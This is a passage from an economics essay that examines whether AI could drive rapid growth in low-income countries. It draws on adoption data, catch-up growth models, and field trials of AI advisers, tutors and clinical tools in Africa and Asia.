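If the hourly cost of robots halved every three years, the robot would match the Indian wage after nine or ten years. Latham-Proença uses the same reasoning to estimate how far poor countries will lag behind rich ones:

lag = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(how much less favourable the ratio of machine cost to labour cost is in the poor country)

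A tenfold disadvantage and a three-year halving time give a lag of ten years, the model's central figure. In the farm example, the disadvantage is about 45-fold if US farmers can borrow at 10 percent, which gives a lag of 16 or 17 years. The disadvantage is smaller in jobs where low-paid workers also produce less per hour. Latham-Proença's example is an accountant in Malawi who may earn a thirtieth of a Seattle accountant's wage but also completes fewer accounts.

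Low wages also limit the gain once robots arrive, because a robot can't save its owner more than the wage it replaces, however cheap it becomes. In the growth formula, a $20,000 robot that does 2,000 hours of work has a q of only 0.05 if the work is worth 50 cents an hour, compared with 1.9 if it is worth $19 an hour. For q to reach 1 in the Indian example, the robot would have to cost $1,000. With 25 percent saving and a robot that wears out in five years, 20 percent growth would require a price of about $600.

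Robots could escape this limit by doing more valuable work, such as making electronics for export. But a company that can use robots instead of cheap labour has less reason to build its factory in a poor country, as Patel argued to Amodei. Wages could also rise for other reasons until robots became worth using. Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages can eventually trigger full automation even if robots stop improving. This suggests that poorer economies would first need a long period of ordinary growth.

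Office work could change much sooner because automating it doesn't require expensive robots. An AI accountant may cost less than a local one even in Malawi. But most people in low-income countries don't work in offices, so the limits of automating only part of the economy would still apply.

### Who owns the machines

If machines did most of the work and foreigners owned them, a country's GDP could grow fast while its people gained little. Gross national income (GNI) is a better guide to what residents earn, because it leaves out foreigners' profits and adds residents' income from abroad.

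Suppose foreign companies build automated factories and data centres that raise a country's GDP by 50 percent over five years. GDP then grows by 8.4 percent a year. If local workers and suppliers receive a tenth of the new output and the foreign owners receive the rest untaxed, residents' income rises by only 1 percent a year. A 25 percent tax on the profits would raise that to 3.1 percent. (These figures ignore depreciation.)

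Guyana's oil boom has created a gap of this kind, but countries without oil can have one too. Irish GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved intellectual property there. Ireland's statisticians now publish a modified measure of national income that removes much of this distortion, and that measure is less than 60 percent of GDP. AI models are also intellectual property, so companies can move them between countries on paper.

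Most people in poor countries live on earnings from their own work, so they could miss out on the gains from automation even if local people owned the machines. If output grew by 20 percent a year for ten years while total wages stayed the same, labour's share of income would fall from 60 percent to about 10 percent. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall under full automation, depending partly on how scarce natural resources become.

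In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn that new technologies tend to reduce the need for labour and natural resources and let a few companies take most of the market. This would reduce demand for what many poor countries sell and favour rich countries, where most leading technology companies are based. Taxing the machines' foreign owners would help, but high taxes could drive them away, since the machines can operate almost anywhere. A country with scarce minerals, land or cheap power would be in a stronger position because the owners would have a reason to stay.

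## How AI spreads, and why access is not yet productivity

Robots will probably reach poor countries late because labour there is cheap, but software can arrive immediately. A phone owner in Lagos can use an AI model the day a company releases it in California. This will raise Nigeria's output only if people start using the model (adoption), use it often and for work that matters (intensity), and produce more as a result (productivity). A country can move quickly through one of these steps and still be very slow at the next.

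Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found this pattern in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), which covers 25 technologies over about two centuries. They estimated how long each technology took to reach a country and how heavily the country then used it. New technologies now reach poor countries much sooner after rich ones, but the gap in how heavily the two groups use them has grown. They calculated that these two trends account for 80 percent of the widening of the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

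The delay before new technologies spread to lower-income countries has shrunk. According to the World Bank, high-income countries began using the steam engine about 80 years before lower-income countries adopted it widely. The delay was 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers.

### The mobile-phone comparison

Amodei expects AI-enabled technologies to spread through ordinary markets, as mobile phones did in sub-Saharan Africa. Phones are a good precedent for speed, since the region went from about 2 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2000 to more than 80 now. Private companies built the masts, customers could buy a few cents' worth of calls at a time, and people could use a phone without being able to read.

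Phones also made people better off. When mobile phones reached fishing towns in Kerala, in southern India, crews could call from their boats to find out which market was short of fish. Robert Jensen found in *The Digital Provide* (2007) that fishermen's profits rose by about 8 percent and consumers paid about 4 percent less for fish. Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016) that M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone, had lifted 2 percent of Kenyan households out of poverty.

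But phones did not bring miracle growth. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa grew by a little over 2 percent a year from 2000 to 2014, when high commodity prices also helped. Income per person was about the same in 2024 as in 2014, although phones kept spreading. Phones may still have helped, since income might have fallen without them. But phones are a much better precedent for how many people AI could reach than for the 10 points of growth that Amodei expects from the spread of technology.

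### Who uses AI now

AI arrived even faster than phones. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70 percent of its traffic came from the United States. Within six months, middle-income countries accounted for half of the traffic, according to the World Bank.

Adoption is far less even. The World Bank estimated the share of internet users who used ChatGPT in April 2025. This share excludes people who are offline, so the last column multiplies it by the share of the population that uses the internet.

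| Country group | Internet users who use ChatGPT | People who use the internet | ChatGPT users among all people |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | nearly 25% | 93% | about 23% |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% | about half | about 2.4% |
| Low-income | 0.7% | about a quarter | about 0.2% |

An internet user in a high-income country was 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, according to rough estimates based on website traffic. The estimates count internet addresses rather than people, which probably inflates the figure for rich countries, where more people own several devices, but the gap is too large to be a measurement error. Jobs in high-income countries were only about 3 times as exposed to AI, so most of the gap has causes other than the kind of work people do.

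The ChatGPT figures are more than a year and a half old and cover only one product. Microsoft (2026) estimates how many people use any generative AI product, from anonymised data that it adjusts for internet access and the devices people own.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
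| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* gives the figures for early 2026, and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives the latest ones. Both describe the gap between North and South as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly moved because use has grown by about a quarter in both groups. At its recent pace, the South would reach the North's present level in about four and a half years, a very short lag by historical standards.

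The South's average doesn't show how widely AI is used in the poorest countries, though, because the group also includes many richer ones. It also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who works with one all day.

Anthropic compares each country's use of its Claude models with the amount its working-age population would predict. In September 2025, Singapore's use was 4.6 times the predicted amount, India's 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Anthropic found that, across countries, 1 percent more income per person was associated with 0.7 percent more use. A country with a tenth of another's income per person would therefore use Claude about a fifth as much per person.

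Income may not limit AI use in middle-income countries. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between income and AI use does not hold among these countries. Splitting countries into groups makes any link harder to detect, but the result suggests that India or Kenya could use more AI without first becoming richer. Anthropic's researchers saw "no evidence that low use countries are catching up", nor that high-use countries were pulling away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. That fits the steady ratio in Microsoft's data.

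Among firms, the gap is widest for the most demanding uses. The World Bank surveyed registered firms in the United States and six developing countries, including India and Kenya.

| Firms using AI in 2026 | Six developing countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, firms with 5–19 workers | 17% | 24% |
| Chatbots, firms with 20 or more | 27% | 51% |
| AI agents or automated processes, firms with 5–19 workers | 8% | 14% |
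| AI agents or automated processes, firms with 20 or more | 14% | 42% |

Larger US firms were about twice as likely to use a chatbot as larger firms in the six countries, but three times as likely to use AI agents or automate a process with AI. The two groups were almost equally likely to use basic digital tools, such as websites, messaging apps and spreadsheets. Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern for earlier technologies, but with AI it has appeared in only four years.

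Encouragingly, 21 percent of the Nigerian firms that mainly keep handwritten records were using AI, mostly chatbots on phones. But an AI agent can't manage stock that is recorded only in a notebook, so these firms would have to change how they work before they could use AI for much more.

### Phones, data and language

Cost is a major reason people remain offline. In low-income countries, a typical smartphone costs about 60 percent of a month's income, compared with 4 percent in high-income countries, according to the World Bank. A basic home broadband subscription takes another 29 percent of monthly income. Even after decades of rapid spread, only 63 percent of adults in low-income countries own a mobile phone of any kind.

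The AI boom is making this worse for now, because data centres are buying so many memory chips that phones are becoming more expensive. Governments can offset some of the increase by cutting taxes on phones. After Kenya removed its 16 percent sales tax on handsets, purchases more than tripled, according to the World Bank, although phones were already spreading quickly in Africa at the time. Satellite internet can reach villages that have no mobile mast, and Nigeria and Rwanda have opened their markets to it. People can also use some AI services through an ordinary voice call, which needs neither a smartphone nor the ability to read. They still need a way to charge the phone, and fewer than half of people in low-income countries have electricity.

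Language is the barrier that AI developers can lower most directly. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that language and infrastructure are among the main dividing lines in Microsoft's data. Microsoft credits better models in Asian languages for part of the recent growth in Asia, where use rose fastest in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. But models can learn Korean and Japanese from huge amounts of online text, while many African languages have very little. Local developers are working on this with models such as InkubaLM, which was built from scratch for African languages.

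None of these barriers looks permanent. Prices of electronics have usually fallen, and models are improving in most languages. In lower-middle-income countries, where half the population is already online, lack of access seems unlikely to cause the longest delay. The harder question is how much output would rise if everyone had access.

### How skills set the speed of catch-up

Economists call a country's ability to turn available technology into lasting output its absorptive capacity. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps gave the idea a formal basis in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). In their model, every country can see the frontier's methods, but it takes educated people to understand and adapt them:

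productivity growth = c × (frontier productivity ÷ own productivity − 1)

Here c is the speed of copying, and it rises with skills. Suppose frontier productivity grows by 2 percent a year. A country with a c of 0.5 percent settles at a fifth of the frontier's productivity, because 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2. With a c of 2 percent, it settles at half. In both cases it ends up growing as fast as the frontier. The gap can't keep widening, because a country grows faster the further it falls behind.

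Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel proposed a less forgiving version in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (2005):

productivity growth = own innovation + c × (1 − own productivity ÷ frontier productivity)

The part in brackets can never exceed 1, so copying adds at most c to growth, however far behind the country is. If c plus the growth from the country's own innovation is less than the frontier's growth, the country falls further behind every year.

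The choice between these formulas makes a large difference to how much AI could raise growth. If AI suddenly doubled productivity at the frontier, a country with a fifth of the frontier's productivity, growing by 2 percent a year, would then have only a tenth. In the Nelson–Phelps version, with a c of 0.5 percent, its productivity growth would jump to 4.5 percent, the TFP growth required for 10 percent GDP growth in the growth-accounting example. In the Benhabib–Spiegel version, with a c of 2.5 percent and no domestic innovation, its productivity growth would rise only to 2.25 percent.

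A frontier that keeps speeding up is an even bigger problem. In the Benhabib–Spiegel version, a country without innovation of its own has the long-run productivity, relative to the frontier, shown in the table.

| Frontier growth per year | c = 1.5% | c = 3% | c = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| 2% | falls behind for good | 33% | 67% |
| 4% | falls behind for good | falls behind for good | 33% |

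Suppose AI raises frontier growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, and the country with a c of 1.5 percent starts at 33 percent of the frontier. It falls to 21 percent after 50 years and 15 percent after 100. Its own growth rises slightly, from 1 to 1.2 percent a year after 50 years. Its people are better off than they would have been without AI, but much further behind the frontier.

Benhabib and Spiegel found that the version with a ceiling better fitted data for 1960 to 1995. They identified 27 countries that had too little schooling in 1960 to keep up with the leader, and 22 of them had slower productivity growth than the leader over the next 35 years. The threshold was an average of less than two years of schooling, and by 1995 only four countries were still below it. That is reassuring if the frontier keeps moving at its old pace. If AI speeds it up, the threshold rises, and countries that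 have been catching up could start to fall behind.

In this version, AI can bring double-digit growth only by raising c or by increasing poor countries' own innovation. A country at a fifth of the frontier with no innovation of its own would need a c of about 5.6 percent, more than twice the 2.5 percent in the example, to reach productivity growth of 4.5 percent.

### Management and ill-suited technology

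Besides schooling, c depends a lot on how well people run firms. In the six-country survey, the World Bank found that firms with better-than-median management practices were about 17 percentage points more likely to use AI. That doesn't prove that good management leads to adoption, since well-run firms also tend to be bigger and richer.

An experiment in India is better evidence that management matters. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen textile plants near Mumbai several months of free consulting on practices such as tracking stock, recording defects and maintaining machines. Productivity at these plants rose by 17 percent in the first year compared with the other plants. The practices were decades old and mostly cheap, but many owners had not heard of them or did not believe they would pay. When researchers returned years later, the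 plants had dropped about half of the new practices but were still better run than the others.

In *Management as a Technology?* (2016), Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen estimated that management accounts for about 30 percent of productivity differences between countries. Closing that part of the gap over ten years would make a country with a fifth of US productivity about 1.6 times as productive. Its productivity would grow 4.9 percent a year, just enough for double-digit GDP growth in the earlier example. In a country with half of US productivity, the gain would be only 2.1 percent a year.

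Better management is therefore one of the few channels that could be large enough on its own to produce sustained double-digit growth. But AI would have to raise management across the whole economy to the US standard within a decade, and most workers in the poorest countries are self-employed or work in tiny firms, where there is less to manage.

Some technology is a poor fit even for well-run firms. Susanto Basu and David Weil argued in *Appropriate Technology and Growth* (1998) that an improvement mainly helps people who work with about as much capital as those it was developed for. A better combine harvester doesn't help a farmer who works with a hoe. In their model, a country has to build up its capital before it can use much of the technology invented in the most advanced economies.

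*Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) gives the example of early tractors in sub-Saharan Africa. Manufacturers had designed them for larger farms and more expensive labour, and many stood idle because farmers lacked credit, fuel or anyone to repair them.

AI can also be poorly suited to local conditions. In Nigeria, a medical AI tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests, according to the World Bank. Another tool, for detecting diabetic eye damage, rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the clinics' lighting differed from the lighting in its training data. But software is easier to change than a tractor. A local company can adapt an open model, which anyone may download and modify, for far less than it would cost to build a new one. A chatbot also needs little capital per user, so Basu and Weil's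 argument probably applies less to AI advice than to AI-run factories.

### How long countries stay unproductive

Imam and Temple also studied how often countries have escaped low productivity. They sorted countries into four groups by their level relative to the United States, using boundaries from 1975, and followed 1,097 five-year transitions between 1960 and 2015. The average time in the lowest group follows from the chance of leaving it:

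average years to leave = 5 ÷ chance of leaving within five years

| Measure | Chance of leaving the lowest group within five years | Average years to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Capital intensity | 31.0% | 16 |
| Human capital (mainly schooling) | 15.9% | 32 |
| TFP | 11.4% | 44 |

Countries have built up equipment and schooling much faster than they have learned to use them well. The 44-year average for leaving the lowest group makes progress look slower than it is, because a country leaves only when its productivity passes 65 percent of the US level. A country could rise from 30 to 60 percent and still be in the lowest group. Dividing the countries into groups differently gives averages of 8 to 37 years.

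The spread of the internet did not noticeably help countries leave the bottom. Leaving took an average of 38 years before 1995 and 56 years afterwards, though the difference could be due to chance. This is consistent with the evidence that convergence improved after 1990, because countries in the middle can catch up while those at the bottom stay where they are.

Countries with below-median human capital took an average of 79 years to leave the lowest productivity group, compared with 28 years for those above the median. But better-educated countries often started closer to the group's upper boundary. When Imam and Temple controlled for exact starting productivity, the coefficient linking human capital to leaving the group fell from 0.42 to 0.15. When they also controlled for income, it fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

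The link with productivity growth was more robust. If two countries had the same starting productivity, income and capital intensity, but one had human capital at 50 percent of the US level and the other at 70 percent, the second would be expected to gain on the United States by about 0.8 percentage points a year more. That is a worthwhile gain, but it is small next to the 4.5 percent TFP growth in the double-digit example. Schooling may not be the cause either, because countries with good schools also tend to have better management, infrastructure and institutions.

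Imam and Temple then considered what AI might do to these chances:

| Scenario | Average years to leave the lowest productivity group | Implied chance within five years | Countries in that group after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 44.0 | 11.4% | 48% |
| AI's benefits spread broadly | 28.6 | 17.5% | 34% |
| AI mainly helps countries with strong skills | 58.8 | 8.5% | 55% |

Imam and Temple chose how much AI would change the chances without using data on AI, so their scenarios are not forecasts. The scenarios are useful mainly for showing how much would have to change. Even in the broad scenario, a country in the lowest group would stay there for almost three decades on average. To cut that to ten years, AI would have to raise the chance of leaving within five years to 50 percent, more than four times what it has been.

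A country could also grow by 10 percent a year and stay in the lowest group if US productivity rose just as fast. The study is therefore better evidence on whether poor countries will catch up than on how fast they could grow.

### Whether AI can supply the missing expertise

An optimist could reply that all this evidence comes from technologies that needed experts but did not supply expertise. A broken tractor is useless to a farmer who can't repair it. With an AI model, the farmer can find out what is wrong with the tractor, in their own language, and get help with the loan application for the spare part. AI that did the work of scarce experts would raise c, just as it might raise λ in the Solow model. It would raise c most where skilled people are scarcest, whereas new technology usually helps most where they are plentiful.

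The World Bank similarly argues that AI can help less experienced workers do more advanced tasks and can move some tasks, such as screening medical images, from scarce specialists to other staff. AI is also easier to upgrade than earlier technologies. A factory has to buy a new loom to replace an old one, but chatbot users usually get the improved model automatically.

AI might also improve people's skills. Anthropic (2026) found that coursework makes up a larger share of Claude use in the poorest countries than elsewhere. But the World Bank sees early signs that some students are letting AI do their thinking for them. Even if AI tutoring works well, most of today's pupils won't join the workforce for years.

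Evidence that AI can stand in for local experts is still thin. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how a team from the aid organisation International Rescue Committee used Claude in Burkina Faso to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards showed a surge of 25,000 pneumonia cases. They also showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day.

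These are the company's own examples, and the users worked for international organisations that already employ skilled people. AI augmented those people by making them faster, but it did not substitute for missing experts. If the figures are right, more than 4,000 women still gave birth without a health worker, and helping others like them would take staff and transport, which dashboards can't provide.

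The Mumbai experiment supports both sides. Cheap, well-known practices raised productivity by 17 percent, and lack of information was a major reason owners had not adopted them. AI can now give the same advice for almost nothing. But the consultants spent months in the plants, found problems the owners had not noticed and helped them make the changes. An owner who doesn't know that stock control is a problem won't ask a chatbot about it. Even if AI gave every firm the same 17 percent gain, spread over ten years, it would add only 1.6 points a year to productivity growth.

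Imam and Temple think AI could help most where a lack of information or expertise is the binding constraint, as it was for the fishermen in Kerala. The fishermen already had boats, buyers and several markets within reach, so a phone call was enough to raise their profits. Many farmers and small firms in poorer economies also lack credit, equipment or customers, and good advice will be worth less to them until they have those too.

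## What trials of AI in poorer countries found

Researchers can test directly whether AI makes up for missing expertise by giving an AI tool to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who don't have it. Few such trials exist in poorer economies. The World Bank describes a search that found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care. Only 17 tested tools for frontline staff in places with few resources and measured the effect on patients, care or costs.

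### Advice for firms

Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some of the owners could ask questions of a business adviser built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profits. But the published version of the study also splits the owners by how well their firms were doing before the trial. The adviser left weaker firms nearly 10 percent worse off, while stronger ones may have gained more than 15 percent.

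The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. If an AI suggests both a price cut and a new supplier, the owner has to know which one suits the shop. Owners seem to have benefited from the AI only if they already had good business judgement.

In customer support, AI helped the weaker workers most. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied about 5,200 support agents, most of them in the Philippines. Their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies in customer chats. Agents who had it resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents improved by around 30 percent, while the best agents hardly improved. The employer introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who got it early with those who got it late,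 although the study wasn't a randomised trial.

The AI assistant had learned from past chats which replies worked, so it passed the best agents' methods on to everyone else. An agent also finds out within minutes whether a suggestion has solved the customer's problem, while a Kenyan shopkeeper may wait months to learn whether a price cut was a mistake. Agents who had used the assistant stayed faster during outages, so some of the benefit lasted without it.

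Outsourced office work, including customer support, earns roughly 8 percent of Philippine GDP. If the whole industry became 15 percent more productive, GDP would rise by about 1.2 percent under Hulten's theorem. Spread over a decade, that would add a little over 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, provided foreign clients bought the extra work.

### Tutors for pupils

The results from schools are more encouraging. In Ghana, Owen Henkel and colleagues tested Rori, a maths tutor used over WhatsApp, with about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools. Those who had Rori used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. Their maths scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations more than other pupils' scores, a gain that would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of 64 percent of it. The tutor cost around $5 per pupil per year.

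In Nigeria, a World Bank team led by Martín De Simone ran a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft's Copilot while teachers supervised. Scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on a test that also covered AI and computer skills, and by 0.23 in English alone. The programme cost about $50 per pupil. Girls gained most, as did pupils who were already doing well.

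Both programmes added teaching time that the comparison pupils didn't get, so some of the gain may have come from the extra hours. A trial in Sierra Leone, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), avoided this problem by using AI within ordinary lessons. Fab AI, which works on technology for the children who learn least, led the evaluation. For eight weeks, half of the 48 maths classes used Google's Gemini model in two of their four weekly lessons. Those classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. They also got tablets or computers and a new lesson plan built around work in pairs, so AI may not explain the whole gain.

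Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of ordinary progress. That figure is high partly because pupils in developing countries learn little in an ordinary year, about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations by this conversion. The gain also varied widely between pupils. By the trial's estimates, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while one who started one standard deviation below gained only 0.06.

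These three trials had better results than most. Across six studies in five countries, the World Bank puts the average gain at 0.12 standard deviations for 30 sessions, and warns that small pilots may overstate what larger programmes would achieve. In a Turkish trial, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did better than other pupils while they had it, but worse once they lost it. A version designed to protect learning did much less harm. More evidence should come from a similar trial of science lessons in India, which Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga (2026) registered in August as *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*.

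### A second opinion in clinics

The evidence that AI has improved clinicians' notes is clearer than the evidence that it has improved patients' health. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers with three years of college training rather than doctors. Its tool, AI Consult, reads their electronic notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.

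*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the 2026 results of a later randomised trial in the same clinics, run by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues. They assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed more than 9,300 patients for two weeks. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but that could easily be chance. One of the researchers says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that failures were so rare that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

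The AI cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. But the median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without it, so there is no sign that clinicians could see more patients. Better care at the same price and speed is valuable, but it would add little to measured GDP.

Penda was also unusually well prepared. It had used electronic records since 2017 and regularly audited its clinicians. In 2019 and 2020, simple automatic reminders and other improvements, none of which used AI, raised compliance with treatment guidelines from 40 to over 90 percent. The tool probably had less to correct because care was already good. A worse clinic might gain more if it had the computers and records to run the tool.

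A study in Nigeria used a stricter test and found less benefit. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covered 660 patients at two clinics in the city of Kano. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a treatment plan and revised it after reading an AI's comments. A doctor then examined the same patient and judged both plans without knowing which was which.

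The health workers said the AI had helped with 95 percent of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for more than half, but the doctors saw almost no improvement. Before the AI's comments, 38 percent of plans lacked a medicine the patient needed, and the AI reduced that by only 2.5 percentage points. It also led health workers to order over a quarter more tests that the doctors considered useless, although the researchers had designed its instructions to avoid excessive testing. Health workers ordered anaemia tests for 14.5 percent of patients, up from 9 percent, but found almost no additional cases.

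The health workers followed about a third of the AI's suggestions, but were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. Participants in the Kenyan business trial had much the same weakness. University doctors who reviewed a selection of cases from the notes alone still preferred the AI-assisted plans, which suggests that notes can improve more than care does. Reviewers in the Nairobi studies also judged errors from notes.

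*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that an AI made harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent of visits in a study of 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinicians followed them at least partly in 59 percent of those cases, although a later review found that no patient had suffered as a result.

AI comes closest to replacing a scarce expert when it does a whole task, such as reading a medical image. Low-income countries together have fewer than 1,000 radiologists. The World Bank reports that AI screening for diabetic eye damage let clinics in Bangladesh examine almost 40 percent more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients were about 30 percent more likely to follow up a referral when AI graded their scans than when they had to wait for a person to do it. But at health camps in Nigeria, portable X-ray machines with AI made screening much more expensive and found only eight more tuberculosis cases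 than asking about symptoms did.

### Forecasts for farmers

Weather forecasts could reach far more people. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana to receive a monsoon forecast, insurance or neither. The forecast predicted the start of the rains about 40 days ahead, and farmers responded by changing how much land they planted, which crops they grew, what they spent on seed and fertiliser, and whether they ran a business outside farming. The World Bank estimates the benefits at more than half of those from large irrigation schemes.

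The trial shows the value of a good forecast, but not necessarily of AI. The forecast came from a German research institute and drew on "recent advances in weather modeling", according to *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. AI can make such forecasts much cheaper, since a trained model may run on just a laptop. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted monsoon forecasts based partly on AI to about 38 million farmers.

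A forecast is easier to use than general business advice because it answers one question that every farmer has. But crop prices may fall if millions of farmers plant more at once, and a trial in a few hundred villages can't measure that effect.

### Who gained, and what help they had

Participants who started out ahead often gained most, including the stronger firms in Kenya and the stronger pupils in Nigeria and Sierra Leone. Customer support is the main exception. So AI advice has often complemented skill instead of making up for a lack of it, which is discouraging for countries where a lack of skill is the main limit on growth.

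The successful trials also relied on people to organise the work around the AI. In Sierra Leone, teachers prepared the lessons, and each of the 12 schools had a monitor on site to charge devices and fix problems. As a result, 69 percent of pupils in the AI classes used Gemini for the full 12 hours the researchers had asked for. Google and Fab AI say that voluntary use of new educational tools is often around 5 percent. A ministry that distributed tablets without this help would probably see much smaller gains.

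Good results can disappear when a government takes over a programme, even if the method stays the same. In *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya* (2018), Tessa Bold and colleagues found that hiring extra teachers on short contracts raised test scores when a charity ran the scheme, but had no effect when the government did. None of the AI trials in poorer economies has tested whether results last under government management, and the school trials measured results at the end of the programme, not years later.

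Today's models are much better than those in most of these trials. Penda used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Better models should give fewer harmful recommendations, and AI agents could carry out some tasks themselves, so users would not have to sort good advice from bad. But better advice alone might not have helped the weaker Kenyan firms, which received much the same suggestions as the stronger ones.

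### From test scores to growth

Suppose that Sierra Leone gave every pupil the same AI lessons and got the same gain. In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (2012), Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared test scores with growth in 50 countries between 1960 and 2000. Countries whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher on international maths and science tests grew about 2 percentage points a year faster per person. This gives a simple formula:

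extra growth = 2 × lasting gain in scores × share of workers who had the lessons

If every worker had made the trial's gain of 0.26 standard deviations as a pupil, growth would be 0.52 percentage points a year higher. That is probably much too generous, because Hanushek and Woessmann's standard deviation is the spread of scores among pupils in rich countries, while the trial's is the spread among pupils in 12 schools in a single district, who probably differ less from one another. Also, half of the trial's test covered topics that the classes had just studied, and pupils may soon forget some of what they learned.

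In a more cautious case, one standard deviation in the trial equals 0.7 international standard deviations, and half of the gain lasts. Scores then rise by 0.09 international standard deviations, which adds 0.18 percentage points to growth once every worker has had the lessons.

Reaching that point takes decades. The pupils were mostly in their early teens, so they might start work about four years later. The table is based on 40-year careers and a workforce growing by 2.5 percent a year.

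| Years after the lessons begin | Share of workers who had them | Extra growth per year, generous case | Extra growth per year, cautious case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.11 points | 0.04 points |
| 20 | 52% | 0.27 points | 0.09 points |
| 30 | 76% | 0.39 points | 0.14 points |
| 44 | 100% | 0.52 points | 0.18 points |

Even these figures assume that every new worker attended junior secondary school, which fewer than two-thirds of children in Sierra Leone complete. Hanushek and Woessmann's estimate may also be too high, since it fell to about 1.3 points when they accounted for trade openness and property rights. Like other growth regressions, theirs can't prove that better scores caused the growth.

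AI tutoring throughout a child's schooling could achieve much more than eight weeks of tutoring. But even if it raised scores by a full international standard deviation, an enormous improvement, growth would be only 0.4 percentage points higher after ten years, because most workers would have left school before the programme began. For AI to bring double-digit growth within a decade, it has to raise the productivity of adults who are already working.

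### What short trials miss

A trial measures the difference between people who have AI and people who don't, which may not equal the country's gain. Suppose a shop with an AI adviser earns $15 more a week, but $10 of that comes from customers who used to go to a shop without one. The second shop loses $10, so the trial would measure a difference of $25, although the two shops together earn only $5 more.

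Researchers can check for this by randomising whole markets as well as individual firms. David McKenzie and Susana Puerto did so in *Growing Markets through Business Training for Female Entrepreneurs* (2021), a trial of ordinary classroom training in rural Kenya. Three years later, the trained women's profits were about 15 percent higher, and the researchers found no sign that competitors had lost business. Good advice can therefore enlarge a market, at least when a human trainer gives it. The AI trial in Kenya was too short to show whether its stronger firms would also enlarge their markets.

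Trials can also understate the benefits of AI, because useful knowledge spreads. A farmer may pass a forecast on to a cousin in a comparison village, and clinicians without the AI in Nairobi worked alongside colleagues who had it. If the comparison group learns from the people with AI, the measured difference between the groups shrinks even though the total gain is larger.

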